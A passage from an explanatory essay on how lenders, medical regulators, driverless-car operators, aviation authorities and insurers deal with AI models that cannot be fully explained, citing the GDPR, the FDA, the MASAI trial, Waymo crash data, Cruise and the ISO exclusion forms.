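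Language models are even harder to explain, because the Shapley method needs a list of factors. If a model reads an applicant's bank statements and letters, someone has to decide whether to treat each word, sentence or document as a factor, and that choice may change the reasons. The lender could have the model generate an explanation, but it may not match the calculation that produced the decision. It is safer to use the language model only to extract a few agreed facts from the documents, and to use a scorecard to make the decision. The lender then knows the reasons for the decision, provided it checks the extracted facts. The duty to give reasons therefore probably does more to limit what lenders let language models decide than to stop lenders from using them.

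### Guidance on model risk for banks

Supervisors also expect banks to validate, document and monitor the models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on this practice. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), complexity adds to a model's risk, and models that matter more to the business should get stricter oversight. Opaque models may therefore cost more to approve, but the guidance does not prohibit them.

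Validation includes checking that a model's design makes sense. This may mean examining the theory behind the model, but the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. A bank can therefore compare an opaque model with a simpler one, and it should also compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. A bank that urgently needs a model can start using it before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. When a supplier keeps a model's code and data secret, the bank should still learn about the model's design and performance.

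The guidance does not require banks to explain how a model works or give reasons for individual decisions. It is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies call these models "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The exclusion therefore covers the language models whose opacity worries Amodei. The guidance doesn't specifically prohibit banks from using them, but a bank that does has no agreed standard to show its examiners, which might make a cautious bank hesitate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency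 (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

### Explanations under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions whether or not anyone understands the model, so it covers simple scorecards as well as neural networks. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, people must be able to have a human intervene, give their view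 and contest the decision.

A firm can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by buying a score from another company and making the formal decision itself. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

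Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The firm later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by an Austrian court concluded that she needed more information, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers so that she could check the firm's answer.

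The Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and its result. The firm has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in concise and intelligible terms. Giving the customer only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because she could not readily understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

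The GDPR therefore requires a fuller explanation than a US refusal notice gives. The lender must explain the general procedure as well as the result, but need not describe the internal calculation. It could rerun the model with typical credit use and tell the applicant who scored 590 that this would have raised the score to 625 and secured the loan. That would be more useful than three unranked reasons, and would reveal the difference between the two models whose notices looked identical.

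The court ruled that a firm's duty to explain applies however complex the calculation is. A lender therefore cannot lawfully refuse people credit by a model alone if it cannot say which personal data the model used or what procedure it followed. But Dun & Bradstreet had resisted disclosure by claiming trade secrets, and nobody argued that its scoring method was beyond human understanding. The court ruled that a firm making such a claim must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This settles what a firm must do when it can explain its method but would rather not. It is less certain how courts would treat an after-the-fact explanation of a large neural network.

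### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13* (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) comes closest to requiring suppliers to explain the model. Suppliers must design these systems so that the firms using them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The rule requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, which falls well short of full interpretability. A supplier may be able to meet this standard largely by documenting what a score means, how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail.

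Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people affected by a decision ask the firm for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This calls for the reasons behind the decision rather than an account of how the system works internally. The right can apply when a human makes the decision based on an AI output, so it covers cases that GDPR Article 22 does not. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for a broad reading, in which the explanation would cover the specific data used and how the system reached its outcome.

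The European Union postponed Article 13 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. It did so partly because of delays in preparing the technical standards that suppliers would use to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the main requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III moving from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that these uses include credit assessment. For AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, the date moves from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

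The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus delayed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth. The Act's general starting date, August 2, 2026, did not change, so people may already have the right in Article 86. But that right concerns decisions that use high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply.

The transition rules could speed up some deployments. If a private lender puts a credit model into service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk requirements will apply only if the model's design changes significantly on or after that date. A lender that expects to struggle with Article 13 therefore has a reason to deploy early and then avoid significant design changes, though the GDPR would still apply.

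### What explanation rules cost

If a law led lenders to give up complex models, its cost would depend on how much accuracy they lost. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) measured this for US mortgages by comparing a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow. The chance that the model would rate a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who did not was about 0.85 with the logistic regression and about 0.86 with the random forest. A large lender might still find that gain worthwhile, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the switch to the random forest.

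Some comparisons show much larger gains. In 2019, the CFPB published results from Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning. Its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. But Upstart's model also used additional information, such as applicants' education and employment, so the gains didn't come from its complexity alone. Upstart was subject to Regulation B at the time, which suggests that the duty to give reasons doesn't keep machine learning out of lending altogether.

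Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders often don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared tables of meaningful facts. Many models can fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. Rudin also objects that an after-the-fact explanation cannot be completely faithful to a complex model, because if it were, it could replace the model. She proposes that nobody use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

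If Rudin is right about credit data, even a strict rule would burden lenders little, and the mortgage result fits this view fairly well. But the argument concerns structured data. No simple formula can read letters or contracts as well as a language model can, so a strict rule would burden lenders most when they want to use language models, which are also the hardest models to explain.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether regulators should insist on simple models. In their theory, a lender chooses a model, and a regulator with somewhat different aims can understand only a limited amount about it. The regulator can require a model simple enough to understand completely, or allow a complex one and examine a simplified description of it. They find that requiring full transparency is inefficient if the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's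 and the best model is sufficiently complex. In their tests on consumer lending, complex models with well-designed audits gave both the lender and the regulator better results than simple transparent models.

Many explanation tools try to describe a model's average behaviour as fully as possible. A regulator that audits a model with such a tool can use up its limited attention on details that don't concern it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess find that the regulator does better with a tool aimed at the particular problem it fears, such as racial disparities. But a regulator that looks for only one kind of harm might miss another.

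Explanation tools also have to be accurate enough for refusal notices. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Blattner and Spiess to test commercial and open-source tools on credit models of varying complexity. Its *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) found that some tools could reliably identify the factors behind a refusal, even for complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people used the tools. This is fairly good evidence that a careful lender can explain an opaque scoring model well enough for Regulation B, but not that most lenders do. The study's models used tables of credit data, so the findings may not extend to a language model reading an applicant's file.

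## Medicine and driverless cars: approval by testing

Doctors and taxi passengers already rely on neural networks that nobody can fully explain, although Amodei's essay lists safety-critical work among the fields where opacity keeps AI from being used. The US regulators responsible for these networks mostly ask how well a system performs, on whom and under what conditions. Aviation regulators also require software developers to justify every part of a program, which is very hard to do for a network that learned from data.

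### How the FDA authorises AI devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software that diagnoses disease. The usual route to market is 510(k) clearance, for which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If no similar product exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices, of which 1,195 (96%) had 510(k) clearance.

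For software that reads scans, the evidence is typically a study of stored images for which doctors already know the correct diagnosis. The company reports sensitivity, the share of ill people the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. FDA reviewers also ask where the training and test data came from and whether the results hold for different patients and scanners, but they don't ask what the numbers inside the network mean.

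Opacity does matter for software that advises clinicians without reading images. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If they can't, the maker has to pay for an FDA application and supporting studies, but can still sell the product if the FDA agrees.

In 2018, the FDA authorised an AI system, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the images. The system examines photographs of the retina and tells the clinic whether to refer the patient. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%, both above the targets they had set in advance. The system is easier to follow than most because it has separate detectors for signs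 that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages, but each detector is still a neural network. The FDA limited the authorisation to adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and to one model of camera.

A test result applies only to the version that the company tested, which is awkward for products that change often. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that tracks the FDA's decisions, final FDA guidance from August 2025 lets a company submit a plan describing what it intends to change and how it will retest the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company doesn't need to apply again for each of those changes.

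The public evidence is often thin. IntuitionLabs also describes an audit of 691 devices, which found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes, randomised trials, patient outcomes and safety. Companies may have given the FDA more than they published, but a hospital choosing between products can't see it. Much of what the hospital doesn't know about a device is therefore undisclosed test data, which the company could release without any progress in interpretability.

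### Authorised devices and devices in use

By September 4, 2026, the FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study which found that authorisations cluster in specialties that rely heavily on images, while many busy specialties have few. This pattern suggests that opacity is not the main obstacle, because image-reading networks are among the harder ones to explain. They are cheap to test, however, because hospitals have huge archives of scans with known diagnoses.

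Some products on the list may have hardly any users. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers about 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023, and only two kinds of AI device, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each. These figures are now old, and they understate use, because insurers had billing codes for only a few AI procedures and hospitals often pay for radiology software from their own budgets. But a hospital that receives no separate payment for using a device has a good reason not to buy it, even if its model is well understood.

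Surveys of hospitals give a much higher figure. The US health department's technology office found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. This is mostly software that estimates things like which patients will get worse or miss an appointment. Much of it never went through FDA review, so the survey and the FDA's list largely cover different products.

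Some of these products spread before anyone outside the companies selling them had tested them properly. Hundreds of hospitals had a sepsis warning system from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The system used a fairly simple statistical formula, but Epic kept it secret, so hospitals could not inspect it. They would probably have used the system less if they had known more about it.

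### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for a medical AI system comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists there normally read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. The trial tested whether AI could decide which ones needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

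The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some are cancers that the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) found that AI did not make this outcome worse, which is what the study was designed to test. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

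*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, which is too strong a claim. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more.

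Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Kohli also cites earlier reports from the trial, in which radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers at screening. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the woman. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that women in the AI group were less likely to have an aggressive or advanced cancer diagnosed in the following two years, which suggests at least some of the earlier detection was useful.

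Nobody had to explain how the network works to get these results. The trial tested the software and radiologists together, so the results include any effect the software had on the radiologists' judgement. That matters because AI advice has made some radiologists less accurate in experiments. But a person still looked at every image. The software determined how much human attention a woman's scan received, and it was not allowed to give her a clear result by itself.

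The trial also took almost five years from the first enrolment to the main result, by which time a software company will usually have replaced the version tested. The researchers used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, with fairly experienced readers at a single Swedish centre. A hospital with different machines has to judge whether the result would apply there. It could repeat the study on its own scans, but the decision would be easier if someone could show that the network relied on features of the tissue and not on quirks of the machine.

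### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but it does not require them to know how the drug works.

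The philosopher Alex John London relied on this history in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), which argues that a medical AI system should have to be shown to be accurate, whether or not anyone can explain it. Theories about mechanisms are often wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

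The comparison with medicines supports testing, but not the way most AI devices reach the market. A new drug usually has to go through randomised trials in patients, while a 510(k) clearance may rest on a study of stored images. Drugs are also more stable. A lithium tablet made today is chemically the same as one made in 1970, so evidence about the drug accumulates over decades. A neural network can change with an update, and its inputs change when a hospital buys a new scanner.

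Researchers who don't know a drug's mechanism can still know how fast the body clears it and how its effect varies with the dose. They can therefore expect a slightly larger dose to have a slightly larger effect. But a small change in a neural network's input sometimes changes its output completely. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a network trained to detect pneumonia could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, almost without error. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, so the network could use the hospital to predict the disease. It generally did worse on X-rays from hospitals it had not been trained on, which a test at the original hospitals would not have revealed.

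### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have far more autonomy than the software in the Swedish trial, because nobody checks each decision before the car acts on it. Companies do not need US federal approval before selling a new car. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and demand recalls. States decide who may run cars without a driver. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to make its cars available to the public. It needs a further permit from the utilities commission to charge for rides.

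Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest US robotaxi service. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) reports that it operates in 15 US metropolitan areas. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

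Waymo's case for safety has two parts. Before it releases a new version, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, with test results to support each claim. Afterwards, it compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo publishes these rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
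|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row means that Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's researchers calculated the human rates from police reports and mileage for the same areas. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, and adjusted for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that human drivers don't report.

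Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but other evidence supports it. The latest of the peer-reviewed papers that Waymo cites for its method is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. In *Do time of day and day of week matter when comparing Waymo's crash rates*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also adjusted for the hours when the cars drive and still found 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles.

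The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash description and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The 68% figure and Waymo's own 82% can differ without conflicting because the studies count different crashes over different years. The IIHS study also found 81% fewer injury crashes.

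### Why crash statistics work

Driving is unusually well suited to statistical testing. Each mile repeats much the same task, the results can be compared with those of the millions of people who drive every day, and a crash is usually obvious.

Evidence accumulates more slowly for rarer kinds of crash. Suppose a driverless car has half as many crashes per mile as human drivers. To show convincingly that it crashes less often, it has to cover a distance over which human drivers would have about 16 crashes. If it has 8, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a car that crashed as often as human drivers would have 8 or fewer only about one time in 45. At the human rates in the table, this takes roughly 4 million miles for injury crashes and 76 million for serious ones. For deaths, at a national rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, it takes about 1.3 billion miles. Waymo has passed the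 first two distances but not the third, and it does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

The calculation assumes that the cars and roads stay much the same. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its published comparison covers only ordinary streets in five urban areas with hardly any snow, although its cars now also use freeways. Some failures have occurred in conditions that the comparison doesn't cover. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, cars drove past signs that marked closed ramps.

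Hubbard notes that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, so there is nobody inside the car to injure. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the improvement.

Crash rates can also fail to reveal dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The company reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. It said it had finished updating the software on November 17, 2025. But on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, as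 Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

If the regulator is right, this is a fairly clear example of how opacity makes faults harder to fix. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of ordinary code can often see that the fault is gone, whereas engineers may have to retrain a learned system and then watch how it behaves around many more buses. But the fault could also lie in the ordinary software around the network, and NHTSA's query is meant to find the cause.

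Waymo limits uncertainty about how its cars will perform by keeping them inside mapped areas, which it enlarges step by step. In October 2026, it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five metropolitan areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A taxi firm can hire a licensed driver in a new town without first studying how that person handles local junctions, but Waymo can't assume as much about its software, so it has to gather evidence as it grows. Limited understanding of the software therefore probably slows Waymo's expansion, although vehicles, depots and permits take time too.

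### How Cruise lost its permits

People often cite Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, as a warning about AI on the roads. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still ran over her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars, and the utilities commission stopped the company's passenger service. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried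 to show the full video at meetings with regulators, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The employees knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

Engineers established that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car and had lost track of where the woman was, so the car pulled over, as it usually did after a minor crash. Within about five weeks, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour. Better interpretability might have revealed the fault before the crash, but the regulators' complaint about misrepresentation concerned facts that the company already had.

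In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, because the DMV also judged the cars unsafe. But withholding information is especially damaging where approval depends on testing, because regulators who don't look inside the model can rely only on the company's record. That record can lack even basic figures. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not miles driven. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its mileage the way Waymo does.

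### Aircraft software

Authorities in the United States and Europe accept software for airliners mainly through a standard called DO-178C. The developer writes down what the software must do and breaks this into more detailed requirements, until each one corresponds to particular lines of code. An inspector can trace any requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, or trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. The developer must remove code that serves no requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that every condition in every decision can affect the outcome by itself.

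Aviation relies on this procedure because the reliability it demands is too high to confirm by testing. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this point about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

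A neural network fits the standard badly. The code that runs it is short, and developers can easily trace it to requirements, but it only multiplies and adds. The network's behavior depends on the numbers it learned, and nobody can match one of those to a requirement. Tests of the code also reveal little, because almost any input runs the same few lines. This is the strongest support for Amodei's claim, because opacity comes close to barring neural networks from an airliner's most critical functions.

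Traceable software can still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a conventional program pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The program did what its designers had specified, and 346 people died in two crashes.

European regulators have begun to adapt the rules. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for AI that assists pilots or works alongside them, but not for systems that act without human oversight. The agency asks developers to set requirements for the training data and the learning process, because they can't set requirements for individual numbers in the network. It also asks for explanations suited to the system's users.

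Very small networks may allow mathematical proof, which is better than testing alone. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones made up of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. They proved that the networks had certain safety properties, such as not advising a turn when none was needed, and found one case in which a network broke such a rule. The method does not scale to networks with millions of neurons.

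Engineers can pair a larger network with a simple conventional program that takes control whenever the aircraft approaches a limit, such as a minimum height. They certify this program to the full standard and can leave the network unexplained, provided the program can always fly the aircraft safely from that point.

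## Liability and insurance for AI errors

A firm that doesn't know how often a model will fail could still use it if an insurer agreed to pay for the failures. But the insurer also has to estimate the failure rate, and it usually knows less about the model than the firm does. If the insurer refuses to cover AI errors, the firm, the model's developer or the person harmed bears the loss.

### How an insurer sets a price

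To set a premium, an insurer estimates frequency, the number of losses it expects in a year, and severity, the average cost of each. It multiplies them to get the expected loss, then adds its running costs, a profit and the cost of keeping money in reserve for bad years. For warehouse fires, it can estimate both frequency and severity from decades of claims.

An insurer often has to guess an AI model's error rate. In the earlier example, the bank's model misdirected either 1 or 20 payments in a million, at $2 million each, so the bank's expected loss is either $2 or $40 a payment. An insurer that considers the two rates equally likely has to charge at least $21 a payment, but the model saves the bank only $5 a payment. If the odds were 98:2 in favour of the lower rate, the insurer could charge about $2.76, and a bank that could not survive a single $2 million loss might pay that.

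At even odds, the price would also drive away the safest customers. A bank that had tested its model and knew it had the lower rate would not pay $21 to cover an expected loss of $2. This effect, which economists call adverse selection, would leave the insurer with the riskier banks, and it would have to charge them $40.

Insurers often can't tell which AI models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether the safeguards it describes exist. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this gap in knowledge the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Much of the gap comes from a lack of disclosure, which insurers could reduce with better questionnaires and audits, without any progress in interpretability.

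The size of losses is also uncertain, even for false statements by AI systems. One cost Air Canada CAD 812, while the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over its AI search summaries. CSIS lists losses ranging from Air Canada's to $1.5 billion, but some did not come from a model's unexplained mistake. The largest is Anthropic's copyright settlement, and another is $25 million that criminals stole from the engineering firm Arup using faked video.

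Data on past insurance claims also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a customer that always uses the latest model could give it tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. The report also estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the largest losses appeared to grow. The data are noisy, but if both trends are real, an insurer relying on old claims would overestimate the frequency of incidents and underestimate their severity.

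### One fault, many claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because a bad year for one is then usually an ordinary year for the rest. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI error. The insurer holds enough money to pay all claims in at least 199 years out of 200, roughly what European regulators require, and investors want a 10% annual return on that money. In one case, each firm's model fails separately, while in the other, all the firms use the same model and a single fault hits them all at once.

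| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for a very bad year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Annual cost of the reserve | $0.9 million | $99 million |
| Premium per firm, before running costs | $10,900 | $109,000 |

The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the shared fault makes insurance ten times as expensive. Few firms would pay $109,000 a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

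Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, thinks insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this concentration was the clearest new problem for insurers. Many claims can also come from a single customer. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products.

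A single fault can affect many customers at once even when engineers understand the software. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and engineers could explain exactly what had gone wrong. Opacity in an AI model makes it harder for an insurer to judge how likely a shared fault is or which customers it would affect.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers cover each customer's own mistakes and exclude faults in the underlying model, but they warn that such an exclusion is unenforceable without adequate logs of what the system did. The insurer would have to establish which kind of fault caused each loss. Even with logs, it may be hard to tell whether the model was faulty or the customer gave it poor instructions.

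### Insurers begin to exclude AI

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims were likely to increase. Berkley's proposed exclusion was especially broad, covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic cited AI's opacity, telling the *Financial Times* that it was "too much of a black box".

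Standard forms made exclusions easier to adopt. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the wording on which most US general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each removes:

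| Form | Claims it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work |

The forms apply to any system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". They make no exception for a model that its developers understand, so better interpretability would not restore a customer's cover unless insurers changed the wording or stopped using it. The forms could also exclude claims with only a slight link to AI. A builder who used AI only for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it.

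By the end of July 2026, insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force, according to figures from Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). These records are regulatory filings, although a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), treats the 2,369 as a count of policies in its headline. An insurer may make many filings and then attach the exclusion to every policy it sells, or to none. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, according to CSIS.

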